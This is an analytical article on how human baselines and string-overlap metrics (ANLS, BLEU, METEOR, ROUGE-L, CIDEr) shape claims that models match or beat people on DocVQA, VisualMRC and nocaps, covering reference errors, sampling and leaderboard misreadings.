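Both teams also worked on the form of the answers. When a training question had several acceptable answers, Liu and colleagues trained NEXT-8B on the one closest to what the model already tended to output, as measured by the Levenshtein similarity that the leaderboard uses. This raised the score by 0.23 points. ORCA's last model restores missing spaces and adjusts punctuation to match the page, which adds about 0.1 points. These gains are small, but the whole gap between NEXT-8B and the volunteers, whose answers nobody tidied up, is 0.83 points.

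### What a gap of 0.83 points means

NEXT-8B trails the volunteers by 0.83 points, which is equivalent to full credit on about 43 of the 5,188 questions. It might have given 43 more answers that scored zero than the volunteers did, about 430 more that each lost a tenth of the credit, or some mixture. These would be very different failings in a system for processing invoices, and the average can't distinguish them. NEXT-8B's lead of 0.03 points over Qwen3-VL is worth about one and a half questions, which is no evidence that either model is better.

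Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between NEXT-8B and people. If the test questions are a random sample of those workers might have written, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about 0.6 points either way, which leaves the volunteers ahead. This interval accounts only for random variation in the choice of questions. The choice of volunteers could matter more because there were so few of them, and a different group from the same institute might well have scored half a point less.

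The other worry is that some reference answers are wrong. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark about long documents, explains why this matters more as models improve. A wrong reference answer to a hard question doesn't lower a weak model's score, because the model would have missed the question anyway, but it denies a strong model credit for a correct answer. Scores alone can't show whether the resulting limit comes from wrong reference answers or from the models' ability.

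The problem was large in that benchmark. Another team, in *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026), used an automated check to flag 342 items, reviewed them by hand, changed 251 and removed 16. The team removed nine of the ten questions about air pollution in India and Thailand because the benchmark had paired them with a document about digital marketing. Many of the 251 changes only fixed typing errors or unclear wording, so not all of them corrected wrong answers.

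DocVQA is probably much cleaner, since its questions are simpler and a second group of workers answered each one independently. Most of the evidence comes from LandingAI, which has an interest in the result. The company ran its own system on the 5,349 validation questions and published every miss. It attributed 18 misses (0.34% of the validation set) to "dataset issues", meaning a doubtful reference answer or an ambiguous question.

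Some of the 18 cases are convincing. One reference answer gives a study number as "T0X 068ArB", with a zero in place of the letter O, where the system answered "TOX 068 A+B". For the question "What type of report is this?", the only accepted answer is "Preliminary", although "nutrition survey" seems just as good.

Others look more like the system's own mistakes. It read the addressees of two letters as "Dr. Darley" and "Dr. Warley", but the reference answer for both is "Dr. Darby". A third letter in the gallery is addressed to a William J. Darby, so the annotators were very likely right. In two more cases, the system replied that it could not find an answer. One of these questions asked for the carrier code of Braniff International, and the reference answer, BN, is the airline's real code.

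LandingAI checked only the questions its system had missed, but a wrong reference answer would escape this check only if the system gave the same wrong answer. The system missed 63 questions, so even if the reference answer were wrong in every case, that would be 1.2% of the questions. The real share of wrong reference answers is probably well below 1%, provided that the company marked its system's answers as strictly as it reports.

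If half a percent of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect reader would score at least 99.5, and somewhat more in practice, because ANLS also gives partial credit for answers that resemble a faulty reference ("TOX 068 A+B" would earn 0.73 against the faulty study number). The human baseline of 98.11 would be more than a point below that ceiling, so a model could pass it by reading accurately and copying the expected format. Wrong reference answers tend to lower human and model scores alike, since both lose credit when they read the page correctly. They compress good scores into a narrow band near the top, but are unlikely to have produced the volunteers' lead.

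### A claim to have passed the human baseline

Khare and Jagadeesan, who work at LandingAI, report in *DocVQA Benchmark* that the company's system answers 99.16% of the questions correctly and "exceeds human-level performance". The system converts each page to text once, recording the position of each piece, and a language model then answers all the questions from this text without seeing the image. If nearly all of DocVQA can be answered this way, the benchmark tests transcription and lookup far more than any further understanding of pictures.

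The claim about humans is weak as it stands. The 99.16% score is for the validation set, whose answers are public, while the volunteers answered the test set. The score also excludes 18 disputed questions, all of which the system had missed, and including them lowers it to 98.82%. An earlier version scored 95.36%, and the improvement came partly from prompts that the company had adjusted to help with tricky documents in this dataset. Khare and Jagadeesan compare the result with an "estimated" human baseline of 96–98%, although the measured baseline had been public since 2020.

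They also describe exact match as the official DocVQA metric, but the leaderboard ranks by ANLS. This mistake works against them, because the volunteers' exact match score was only 94.36%. The earlier version of the system scored a point higher than that, and the final version scores more than four points higher. Machines may well have overtaken the volunteers on exact match because they can learn to copy "(16.1%)" with its brackets, which people tend to leave out. Anyone who reported only exact match could claim that models have beaten people on DocVQA, while the ANLS scores for January 2026 still put people ahead of both NEXT-8B and Qwen3-VL.

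There is some doubt about LandingAI's marking, however. Answers had to match a reference answer exactly, so it is surprising that hardly any of the 63 misses differ from it only in format. For many of the successes, the gallery shows the whole list of reference answers as the system's answer, such as "5-20-98 | 5.20.98" for the date of a fax, so readers can't see what the system actually wrote. A score on the test set, which LandingAI announced as its next step, would be better evidence.

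### Where string similarity and human judgement differ

The misses that LandingAI published also show how much credit ANLS gives to wrong answers. The system read the date "8/11/97" as "8/1/97", which would score 0.86. It named the sender of a letter as S. L. Hollingsworth instead of D. J. Hollingsworth, which would score 0.89, and gave an address as 1725 St. Mary St. instead of number 1125, which would score 0.88. These answers would average almost 0.88, although an office that relied on them would have the wrong day, person and building.

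Nourbakhsh and colleagues tried to measure how often people disagree with such scores. They designed an alternative, SMuDGE, which combines two scores. The first is based on how closely the answer matches the reference, and numbers must be correct apart from some differences of scale. The second is based on how far the answer is from the reference answer on the page, and an answer that doesn't appear on the page scores zero. This location score makes up three quarters of the total in the version they used for most tests.

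One of their examples is the reference answer "up to 12 milligrams". ANLS gives about 0.6 to "up to 12 mgs", which is correct, and 0.95 to "up to 1z milligrams", which has lost the number. SMuDGE gives 0.93 and 0.75, so it at least puts the two answers in the right order. But 0.75 is still a lot for an unusable quantity. (Another of their examples doesn't work. They have ANLS giving half a point to "26" when the reference answer is "12", but turning one into the other takes two edits, so the score is zero.)

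To compare the metrics with human judgment, the researchers picked questions where ANLS scored one model's answer higher and SMuDGE scored the other's higher. Three researchers saw the question, the reference answer and both models' answers, and judged which model deserved the higher score or whether both deserved the same. At least two of the three agreed on 28 cases from DocVQA, 86 from a version of DocVQA with several pages per document and 66 from a benchmark of infographics. On all three benchmarks, the judges' decisions matched SMuDGE's ranking in most cases.

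This is decent evidence that SMuDGE is better when the two formulas conflict. It can't show how often ANLS is wrong, because the researchers deliberately left out all the pairs on which the formulas agreed, and 28 cases is a small sample for DocVQA. The judges sometimes disagreed with both formulas' scores. Asked for the date of a letter, one model replied "The date of the letter is August 1, 1983.", which is right but scores zero on ANLS. The other replied "August 1983" and got nearly 0.8. SMuDGE scored the first answer much higher, but the judges thought the two should have scored the same.

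Switching formulas changed the leaderboard less than these examples might suggest. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues rescored the top ten entries from September 2024, humans stayed first and Qwen2-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, stayed second, while all the others moved by at least one place. On questions with purely numerical answers, though, humans scored below two models. The researchers attributed this to people rephrasing numbers, as in "-16.1%" and "about 1,700". A formula that is strict about numbers catches misread digits but can also lower people's scores for writing a number in their own way.

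ANLS\*, a 2024 extension of ANLS, takes account of the type of answer and can handle answers with several parts. It still compares strings, so it can still mark correct answers wrong. MADQA's developers found that 35% of the answers that ANLS\* scored zero on their 2026 benchmark, which covers collections of PDF files, were correct.

That figure may not carry over to DocVQA, where most answers are short and copied from the page. If it did, the volunteers would regain credit for about 26 of the estimated 75 answers that scored zero, or half a point. NEXT-8B lost more points, so it might gain more from the same correction, and the volunteers' 0.83-point lead could shrink by about a third from the change in scoring alone.

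## VisualMRC: a human baseline taken from part of the test set

The volunteers who set the human baseline on DocVQA answered every test question, usually with a few words copied from the page. Tanaka, Nishida and Yoshida (2021) built VisualMRC, a benchmark of questions about web pages, at NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company. Its answers are full sentences, and its human baseline comes from less than half of the test set.

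VisualMRC is built from 5,599 screenshots of web pages from 35 internet domains. Workers drew boxes around usable pieces of content, such as an encyclopedia entry with a table, which produced 10,197 images, each with at least three sentences of printed text. Other workers wrote three questions about each image and answered them in their own words. The average answer has 9.53 tokens (roughly, words), compared with 2.43 in DocVQA. One question is what percentage of people in Cape Verde are Roman Catholic, and its reference answer is "the percentage of roman catholics in cape verde is 77.3%".

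The workers had to write questions with only one answer, and the benchmark stores one reference answer for each. But the same answer can be worded in many ways. Both "Roman Catholics make up 77.3% of the population" and "77.3%" are as correct as the reference answer, though neither is worded much like it.

### One worker answers and another checks

For the human baseline, Tanaka and colleagues randomly picked 3,000 of the 6,708 test questions, covering 1,000 images. A worker they call reliable answered the questions, and a second reliable worker checked the answers. The researchers then scored the checked answers against the dataset's original answers, using the same formulas as for the models.

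The paper's wording suggests that one person answered all 3,000 questions. At a minute per question, that would take 50 hours, long enough for the person to develop a consistent way of answering and to tire of the task.

Because a second worker checked the answers, it is doubtful that the human score measures one person's performance. Tanaka and colleagues don't report how many answers the second worker rejected or what happened to them. If rejected answers were corrected or dropped, the score reflects two people's work, and the first worker alone would probably have scored lower. If almost none were rejected, the score is close to one person's performance, though that person was chosen for being reliable. On VQA v2, an ensemble of 46 models was compared with individual people. On VisualMRC, the humans may have had the extra help, since nobody reviewed the models' answers before scoring.

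However, the check probably changed the score less than it would have in a multiple-choice test, because the second worker was looking for wrong answers, while the scoring formulas mostly compare wording. If the first worker had typed just "77.3%" for Cape Verde, the answer would have passed the check but scored badly.

### People lead on four measures out of five

Tanaka and colleagues compared the worker with two models of their own, LayoutT5 and LayoutBART, which extend the language models T5 and BART. Both receive the question and the words that OCR software found on the page. They also receive each word's position, its appearance and the type of region it belongs to, such as a heading, a caption or a table. This extra information helped with the question about Cape Verde. A version of T5 that received only the text answered "less than 1 percent", a figure from elsewhere on the page,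 while LayoutT5 found the right row of the table.

The researchers trained the models on 21,015 questions and used the largest version of each for the human comparison:

| Measure | Human | LayoutT5 | LayoutBART | Human lead over the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 39.6 | 42.1 | 40.6 | −2.5 |
| METEOR | 41.0 | 35.6 | 34.6 | +5.4 |
| ROUGE-L | 57.9 | 54.5 | 55.2 | +2.7 |
| CIDEr | 370.3 | 344.1 | 329.1 | +26.2 |
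| BERTScore | 91.9 | 90.9 | 91.2 | +0.7 |

The first four measures are overlap metrics, which score an answer by the words and phrases it shares with the reference answer. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the words by meaning. CIDEr scores can go well above 100, so its 26-point gap can't be compared directly with the gap on ROUGE-L, even though the number is ten times as large.

The worker is ahead on four of the five measures, but both models are ahead on BLEU-4, because the formulas reward different kinds of overlap. In early 2021, someone looking only at BLEU-4 could have concluded that machines read web pages better than people. Tanaka and colleagues write in their abstract that their model is below humans "on most automatic evaluation metrics". The worker's lead on four measures is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all five compare the same answers with the same references.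 If the worker's style happened to suit the reference answers, several scores would rise together.

None of these figures is a share of correct answers. The worker scored only 57.9 on ROUGE-L, though most of the answers were presumably right, since a second worker had checked them. A version of T5 that received only the question still scored 29.6 on the full test set, because a typical answer repeats part of the question. The useful range therefore starts at around 30, so the human lead of 2.7 points is a little more impressive than it would be on a scale from 0 to 100.

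The paper breaks down the model scores by type of region but not the human score, so it doesn't show where the worker did better. DocVQA's leaderboard breaks down both. The smaller version of LayoutT5 scored 340.9 on CIDEr for questions that depended on a paragraph of text, but only 282.7 for those that depended on a picture. Asked for the colour of "economy" in a diagram, the model answered yellow instead of green. People may well have gained most of their lead on such questions.

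### Why 364.2 doesn't belong beside 370.3

The highest CIDEr score of any model in the paper is 364.2, also for the large version of LayoutT5. This score is not directly comparable with the human score of 370.3, because it comes from all 6,708 test questions and the model had help that it did not have in the human comparison. Comparing the two gives a gap of 6.1 points instead of 26.2, which could lead a reader to conclude that the model had almost caught up.

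The help concerns the layout of the page. OCR software often reads straight across a page with several columns and mixes up their sentences. To avoid this, the system first divides the page into regions and reads them one by one. In what Tanaka and colleagues call the main setting, the model receives regions that workers had drawn and labelled by hand. In the end-to-end setting, software has to find the regions itself, as it would with a new web page. The CIDEr scores show how much this matters:

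| Version of LayoutT5 | Questions | Regions | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | all 6,708 | marked by hand | 364.2 |
| Large | sample of 3,000 | found by software | 344.1 |
| Smaller | all 6,708 | marked by hand | 335.9 |
| Smaller | all 6,708 | found by software | 317.9 |
| Smaller | all 6,708 | none | 292.8 |

The paper is inconsistent about which setting the human comparison used. Tanaka and colleagues describe the experiment as "under the main setting", but the results table and the paragraph discussing it give the end-to-end setting. They also describe the comparison as end-to-end in a Japanese version from March 2021. The inconsistency matters only for the models, because the worker presumably looked at the page in the ordinary way.

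The scores support the end-to-end label. When software had to find the regions, the smaller LayoutT5 lost 18.0 points on CIDEr, 2.4 on BLEU-4 and 2.4 on ROUGE-L. The two sets of figures for the large version differ by 20.1, 2.8 and 2.6 points. LayoutBART shows the same pattern on CIDEr, where the smaller version lost 16.0 points and the large version's figures differ by 16.9. If the human comparison had used hand-marked regions, it would be quite a coincidence for harder questions in the sample to lower scores by almost exactly as much as automatic regions usually do, for both models and on several metrics.

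So about 18 of the 20 points between 364.2 and 344.1 come from the regions and about two from the choice of questions. With hand-marked regions, LayoutT5 would probably have scored around 362 on the sample, some eight points below the worker. This is a rough estimate, partly because CIDEr weights words by how common they are in the set of answers being scored. But it suggests that the comparison is misleading mainly because people had done layout work for the model, and only slightly because the questions changed.

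The figure of 344.1 is the right one for judging whether a machine can read a web page as well as a person can, because a person needs no one to mark the columns first. Firestone's "species-fair" comparisons would still permit giving the model hand-marked regions, and a researcher who cares only about language understanding might not want to penalise a model for muddled columns. The region-finding software was also poor, with a mean average precision (how well the boxes and labels match the hand-drawn ones) of 7.86%, so better software might have recovered some of the loss. A comparison with hand-marked regions would still need the same 3,000 questions for the model and the people.

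Readers of the Japanese version can more easily make a similar mistake. Its end-to-end table lists the large models and the worker, who answered the sample, alongside smaller models whose scores match those for the full test set. The smaller LayoutT5 has a BLEU-4 of 41.0 in that table, just above the human 39.6, but the two scores come from different sets of questions.

### What a random sample secures

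The random draw kept the researchers from favouring the worker or the models. The sample is large, at 45% of the test set, and the model scores suggest it was about as hard as the rest. Because the worker and the models answered the same questions, an unusually hard page affected both scores. In these respects the comparison is better than those on SuperGLUE, where people answered a small sample and the models answered everything.

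However, 3,000 questions on 1,000 images give a less precise human baseline than 3,000 questions on 3,000 images would. The test set has about 2,240 images. Drawing questions one at a time would have covered around 1,860 of them, so the researchers almost certainly drew 1,000 images and used all three questions about each. Those three questions share a page and probably a writer. If the page is confusing or the writer liked to answer in long sentences, all three scores are likely to move in the same direction.

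Statisticians can express this loss as an effective number of questions. With three questions per image and a score that is a plain average over questions, the formula is:

effective number = 3,000 / (1 + 2r)

Here r is the correlation between the scores of two questions about the same image. If the scores are uncorrelated, r is 0 and the sample is equivalent to 3,000 independent questions. If r is 0.25, it is equivalent to 2,000, and if the three scores for each image are perfectly correlated, it is equivalent to only 1,000. The paper doesn't report r. The equivalent number may be somewhat lower than the formula implies, because 495 workers wrote all the questions in the benchmark, each covering about 20 images, so one writer's habits can affect questions about many images.

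The sample also represents only the VisualMRC test set. Tanaka and colleagues split the benchmark by internet domain so that the models were tested on websites they had not seen in training. The test pages therefore come from only some of the 35 domains, and a random sample of them can't show how people and models would compare on web pages in general.

Tanaka and colleagues write that the human level was "significantly higher" on every measure except BLEU-4. In research papers, this often means that a statistical test showed the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. They report no test or confidence interval, so they seem to use the word in its everyday sense. Elsewhere, they write that performance was "not significantly decreased" when software had to find the regions, although the smaller LayoutT5's ROUGE-L score fell by 2.4 points. They call the human lead of 2.7 points on the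 same measure significant. In the Japanese version, they write only that people were ahead by a wide margin.

The researchers could easily have run a suitable test by redrawing the 1,000 images at random many times, keeping each image's three questions together, and counting how often the human lead disappeared. The leads on METEOR and CIDEr would probably have remained. The smaller leads on ROUGE-L and BERTScore are harder to judge without the scores for individual questions.

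Even a perfect test of this kind would not show how much scores vary between people, because only one worker was tested. Asking more questions would only measure that worker's performance more precisely. In the VIEW2SPACE panel of five, individual scores ranged over more than eight points on multiple-choice questions, where style plays no part. On VisualMRC, a second person who understood every page equally well but preferred short answers could score far lower, while someone who tended to repeat the question before answering might score higher. Either result would change the human lead without any difference in reading ability.

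Repeating the test with other people would show how stable the baseline is. Zhou, Chen and colleagues did this for Visual7W, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, in *On the Human-level Performance of Visual Question Answering*. Their replication was only partly successful, because participants did significantly worse on "where", "when" and "how" questions than on other types. The researchers traced this to wrong options that were not clearly wrong. VisualMRC has no such options, but its use of a single reference sentence for each question is another source of instability.

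### Later models without a human score

To compare a newer model with the 2021 worker, researchers would have to run that model on the same 3,000 questions. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, has a separate list for this sample, *Document Visual Question Answering on VisualMRC (sampled test)*, but it contains only the three original entries, for LayoutT5, LayoutBART and the human worker.

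Later work has used the full test set. *LayoutLLM* (2024) reports a ROUGE-L score of 55.76 on all 6,708 questions for a model that was not trained on VisualMRC. Its results table has no human score. The human score of 57.9 in the 2021 paper is only 2.1 points higher, but the two scores come from different sets of questions. The conditions probably differed too, since LayoutLLM used the text and layout information supplied with the benchmark and did not have to find the regions itself.

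Other researchers have used different metrics. In *DocVAL*, Guha Neogi, Mohammadshirazi and colleagues (2025) trained a compact model to answer questions about documents and mark where each answer appears on the page. They score the answers with ANLS and the locations with mean average precision, neither of which Tanaka and colleagues reported for the worker. Wizwand's *Document Visual Question Answering on VisualMRC* lists an ANLS score of 73.7 for the model. Although this is higher than the human score of 57.9, the two can't be compared because the human score is measured with ROUGE-L. The same list gives LayoutLLM an ANLS score of 55.8, which appears to be its ROUGE-L score under the wrong heading.

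ANLS is also a strange choice for full sentences. If a person answered the Cape Verde question with "77.3%", the similarity to the reference sentence would be about 0.09, which ANLS counts as zero. A model that repeated the whole sentence but changed the figure to 17.3% would score 0.98. Anyone who still has the worker's 3,000 answers could easily calculate a human ANLS score, but the score would depend heavily on how often the worker wrote complete sentences.

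Later results that do use CIDEr are surprisingly low. Wizwand's *Visual Question Answering on VisualMRC (test)* gives 255.1 for GPT-4 with OCR, and its *Visual Machine Reading Comprehension on VisualMRC* gives 307.5 for IXC 2.5, a model tested in 2024. Both are below the 317.9 that the smaller LayoutT5 reached in 2021. LayoutT5 more likely scored higher because it had trained on thousands of answers written for this benchmark and had learned how the workers phrased them than because it understood web pages better than GPT-4 did. These lists have no human row either.

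Two leaderboards list the 364.2 score without the conditions under which it was obtained. It is the only entry on HyperAI's *Visual Question Answering On Visualmrc*, which mentions neither the hand-marked regions nor the human score. On Wizwand's *visual machine reading comprehension on visualmrc test*, it ranks first, above scores from the end-to-end setting. A reader who compares the human baseline in the original paper with the top score on either leaderboard will find a misleading gap of 6.1 points.

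*MosaicDoc* (Chen, Chen and Xue, 2026) cites VisualMRC as an example of an English benchmark with visually simple documents, and tests models on newspapers and magazines instead.

The closest recent result to the human baseline is in Wizwand's *Visual Machine Reading Comprehension on M3IT VisualMRC*, which lists scores on a repackaged version of the dataset. In March 2026, the 7B version of Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training) had a ROUGE-L score of 57.4, half a point below the worker's 57.9. This comparison calls for caution because the repackaged version may not contain the same questions. Another reason is that Qwen2.5-VL scores 55.7 in its 3B version but only 45.0 in its 7B version. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at reading, so much of the difference may come from how the two models phrase their answers.

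## How BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr score human answers

On VisualMRC, the worker scored below both models on BLEU-4 but well above them on METEOR. Rankings can differ like this because BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr measure different kinds of overlap with the reference answer, and none of them measures whether an answer is true.

BLEU and METEOR come from machine translation, and ROUGE-L from summarization research. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr for image descriptions.

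### BLEU and its brevity penalty

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference. It then does the same for phrases of two, three and four consecutive words. BLEU-4 combines the four results:

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the precision for single words, p₂ for two-word phrases, and so on. The formula multiplies these precisions, so an answer that shares no four-word phrase with the reference scores zero, however many of its single words match.

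The precisions are "clipped", which means that a word counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in a reference. Without this rule, the answer "the the the" would have perfect single-word precision. For example, M4C, an older model that the VisualMRC team tested, answered the question about Roman Catholics in Cape Verde with "the percentage of young women in cape town are about 54% of western somalia". The reference contains "of" only once, so the second "of" doesn't count, and p₁ is 5/14.

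BP is the brevity penalty. Precision alone would favour very short answers, so BLEU lowers the score when the answer (length c) is shorter than the reference (length r):

BP = e^(1 − r/c)

BLEU's brevity penalty (BP) is 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference. Researchers usually add up the phrase counts and lengths for a whole test set before applying the formula, so a single answer without a four-word match doesn't reduce the score to zero. Someone whose answers are 20% shorter than the references overall still gets a BP of 0.78, which lowers the score by about 22% even if every phrase matches.

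### Word order in ROUGE-L and METEOR

ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Other words may stand in between. Dividing its length by the length of the answer gives the precision P, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives the recall R. With equal weight on both, the score is:

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

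Some versions give recall more weight.

METEOR uses precision and recall for single words, but it also accepts words with the same stem, such as "fishing" and "fished", and synonyms. The original version, which Banerjee and Lavie published in 2005, leans heavily towards recall and deducts points when the matching words are scattered:

METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³)

A chunk is a run of matching words that are consecutive in both texts. The original METEOR deducts almost nothing if ten words match in one unbroken run, but halves the score if the same ten words match in ten separate places. Later versions, including the one used for VisualMRC, have different weights but work in much the same way.

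### Why CIDEr can exceed 100

CIDEr also counts phrases of one to four words, but gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the benchmark:

weight = occurrences in the sentence × log(N / n)

CIDEr weights each phrase by log(N/n), where N is the number of items in the set and n is the number whose reference answers contain the phrase. A phrase that occurs in every item's references has a weight of zero, because log 1 is zero. The weighting is meant to favor phrases like "Cape Verde", which are more informative about a particular page than "in the" is.

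CIDEr turns the answer and the reference into lists of weights and measures how similar the lists are by their cosine. The cosine is 1 if the answer and the reference contain the same phrases in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no phrases. CIDEr calculates a cosine for each of four phrase lengths and averages them. If there are several references, it averages over those too.

Most captioning software uses a variant called CIDEr-D, which is harder to game. Unlike CIDEr, it doesn't treat words with the same stem as identical. It also limits the credit for repeated phrases and lowers the score when the answer and the reference differ in length. Vedantam and colleagues multiplied its scores by 10 "to make the CIDEr-D scores numerically similar to other metrics". Benchmark tables usually multiply all their scores by another 100, so the maximum for CIDEr is 1,000.

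The worker's score of 370.3 on VisualMRC is therefore a little over a third of the maximum of 1,000. An answer reaches 1,000 only if it repeats its reference and has at least four words (shorter answers have no four-word phrases to match). When an item has several different references, no answer can reach 1,000, because it can't be identical to all of them.

### Right and wrong answers about Cape Verde

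The reference answer for the Cape Verde question is "the percentage of roman catholics in cape verde is 77.3%". The table scores five other answers against it. The second is the real answer from the text-only version of T5, and the rest are invented:

| Answer | Correct? | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr-D (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the percentage of roman catholics in cape verde is 17.3% | no | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 8.80 |
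| percentage of roman catholics in cape verde is less than 1 percent | no | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 6.47 |
| in cape verde the percentage of roman catholics is 77.3% | yes | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 6.41 |
| roman catholics make up 77.3% of the population | yes | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 1.62 |
| 77.3% | yes | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

(The METEOR column uses the 2005 formula and exact word matches. The CIDEr-D column gives every phrase the same weight, because the real weights depend on the rest of the benchmark.)

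The first answer gets the number wrong but matches 9 of 10 single words, 8 of 9 two-word phrases, 7 of 8 three-word phrases and 6 of 7 four-word phrases. The product of these fractions is 0.6, and its fourth root gives a BLEU score of 0.88. The longest common subsequence is nine of the ten words, which gives a ROUGE-L score of 0.90.

The answer "77.3%" is correct and is probably what most people would say. It is a single word, so it has no longer phrases to match and its BLEU-4 score is zero. Its ROUGE-L precision is 1 but its recall is 0.1, which gives a score of 0.18. A version of ROUGE-L that favours recall would score it lower.

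The first and third answers show how BLEU-4 and METEOR can rank people and models in opposite orders. The third answer is correct and has all ten words of the reference, including the number, but in a different order. The new order breaks up most of the longer phrases, and the answer's BLEU-4 score is 30 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than that of the first answer, which is wrong. METEOR deducts very little for the new order and scores the correct answer nine points higher than the wrong one.

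Something similar may have happened on VisualMRC. The models had trained on the workers' answers, so they could learn that an answer about a percentage tends to begin "the percentage of", and using that opening produces long phrase matches. The worker who set the human baseline presumably had no such training, but was better at finding the right names and numbers. That would give the worker a lower BLEU-4 score and a higher METEOR score than the models. The averages can't confirm this explanation, because other combinations of wording and mistakes could have the same effect.

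METEOR doesn't measure whether an answer is correct either. It gives 0.90 to the answer with the wrong number and 0.38 to the correct sentence about the population. CIDEr's weighting helps only a little here. It weights the number heavily because it is a rare phrase, but it does the same for "roman catholics" and "cape verde", which can be copied from the question.

### A model that never saw the page

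Tanaka and colleagues gave one version of T5 only the question, and it scored 155.0 on CIDEr. M4C, which received the question and the page's text and visual features, scored 98.6. The question-only T5 also scored higher on the other four measures, including BLEU-4 (20.0 against 10.3) and METEOR (18.5 against 12.8).

T5 had learned to write English from a huge collection of text before it was trained on VisualMRC. Most of M4C had no such preparation, and its sentence about Cape Town and Somalia shows the consequences. A fluent model can also form most of its answer by rewording the question. If T5 had written "the percentage of roman catholics in cape verde is" and stopped there, it would have scored 0.89 on BLEU-4 and 0.95 on ROUGE-L without giving a percentage, slightly more than the same sentence scores with a wrong number.

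The blind model presumably got some answers right by luck. About 10% of the benchmark's answers begin with "yes" and under 3% with "no", so "yes" is a good guess for a yes/no question. Through luck and fluency, the blind model scored almost half of the 318.6 that the same kind of T5 scored when it could read the page's text. A model with a CIDEr score of 155 could therefore be reading some pages correctly or none.

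### The same answers can score differently in a sample

CIDEr's phrase weights come from the set of references that researchers are scoring against. Vedantam warns in the notes to the published code that a set with only one image will score zero by default. Every phrase in its references occurs in all of the set's images, so all the weights are zero and even a perfect description scores zero. For very small sets, Vedantam recommends taking the weights from COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs.

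RL4LMs, a library for training language models, includes an adapted copy of the scoring code. The code counts how many items have each phrase in their references, then subtracts the logarithm of that count from the logarithm of the number of items. It treats a phrase that occurs in no reference as if it occurred in one.

On VisualMRC, a phrase that occurs in only one question's reference has a weight of log 6,708, or 8.81, when researchers score the full test set, and 8.01 when they score the sample of 3,000 questions. The weight of a common phrase hardly changes. A word found in 37% of all answers will be in roughly 37% of a random sample, so its weight is about 1.0 in both. Rare phrases therefore matter a little less in the sample.

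This can raise or lower an answer's score. Suppose "the", "of", "in" and "is" each have a weight of 1, "percentage", "make", "up" and "population" each have a weight of 4, and the other words are as rare as possible. If we count only single words and ignore the length penalty, the answer with the wrong number would score 810 in the full set and 812 in the sample, because missing a rare word lowers the score less in the sample. The score for the correct answer "roman catholics make up 77.3% of the population" would fall from 691 to 676, because its matches are mostly rare words.

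The VisualMRC worker and the models answered the same sample, so this problem doesn't affect the comparison between them. But it does affect the estimate that the choice of questions lowered LayoutT5's score by about two points, because the drop could come from harder questions, changed weights or both. Anyone who still has the model's answers could separate the two effects by scoring the sample again with weights from the full test set.

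### One reference or several

Additional references help because they cover more ways of giving the same answer. ROUGE-L and METEOR use the score from the best-matching reference, so adding one can raise a score but not lower it. If VisualMRC also included "77.3%" as a reference, a person who typed only that would score 1.00 on ROUGE-L instead of 0.18.

CIDEr averages over the references instead. With equal phrase weights, the same person's score would rise only from 0.26 to about 1.4 out of 10, while the sentence with the wrong number would fall from 8.8 to 4.4 and still score higher. Vedantam and colleagues collected 50 references per image because an average needs many references before it reflects how people usually describe something. In their pilot study, a simple version of ROUGE agreed with people about which of two sentences was closer to the references 63% of the time with one reference,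 the number VisualMRC has, and 77% with five.

The number of references also changes the human baseline. When researchers have several human answers per item, they often score each against the others, so a human answer has one reference fewer than a model's. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with people on 1,227 photographs, each of which had three critiques from Reddit users. They scored each model's critique against all three, but each person's against only the other two.

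With this arrangement, people scored 0.147 on ROUGE-L, and so did the best model, Gemma-4-31B. On 400 photographs with at least six critiques, the researchers then varied how many they used:

| Human critiques per photograph | References for each person | Human ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.121 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.144 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.156 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.165 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.172 |

Adding a fourth critique raised the human baseline from 0.144 to 0.156, above the best model's 0.147, even though nobody's writing had changed. The two figures come from different sets of photographs, but the human score with three critiques was slightly lower on the 400 photographs than on all 1,227, so the smaller set probably didn't favour people.

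The row with four critiques is fair in one respect, because each person gets three references, as the model does. The rows below it would be unfair to the model unless it also got more references. Ghiasvand and colleagues also tried giving the models only two references, which lowered Gemma's score to 0.135, compared with 0.147 for people. Both corrections put people about 0.01 ahead, so the original tie seems to have come from the extra reference.

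A small change to the prompt, asking for fewer words, reversed the order again. Gemma had been asked for 50 to 150 words and wrote 122 on average, while people wrote 54. When the researchers asked for 30 to 60 words, Gemma's score rose to 0.163, higher than the human score with four critiques.

### nocaps: people behind on CIDEr but ahead with human judges

Scores on the overlap metrics have led to claims of superhuman performance in image captioning, where the task is to describe a photograph rather than answer a question about it. Models already far outscored people on COCO in 2018, when a model called UpDown scored 116.2 on CIDEr and people scored 85.4. Agrawal, Desai and colleagues (2018) introduced *nocaps*, a harder benchmark with nearly 400 kinds of object, such as dolphins and accordions, that the training captions rarely or never mention. They believed it was the only captioning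 benchmark on which people still outscored the best models.

Workers wrote 11 captions for each of the 15,100 photographs. The researchers drew one at random to represent people and scored it against the other ten, which also served as references for the models. On this benchmark, UpDown scored 54.3 on CIDEr and people scored 85.3. BLEU-4 barely registered the difference, with 19.2 for the model and 19.5 for people. (The human CIDEr scores on COCO and nocaps are almost identical, but this is a coincidence. The benchmarks have different numbers of references and different phrase weights.)

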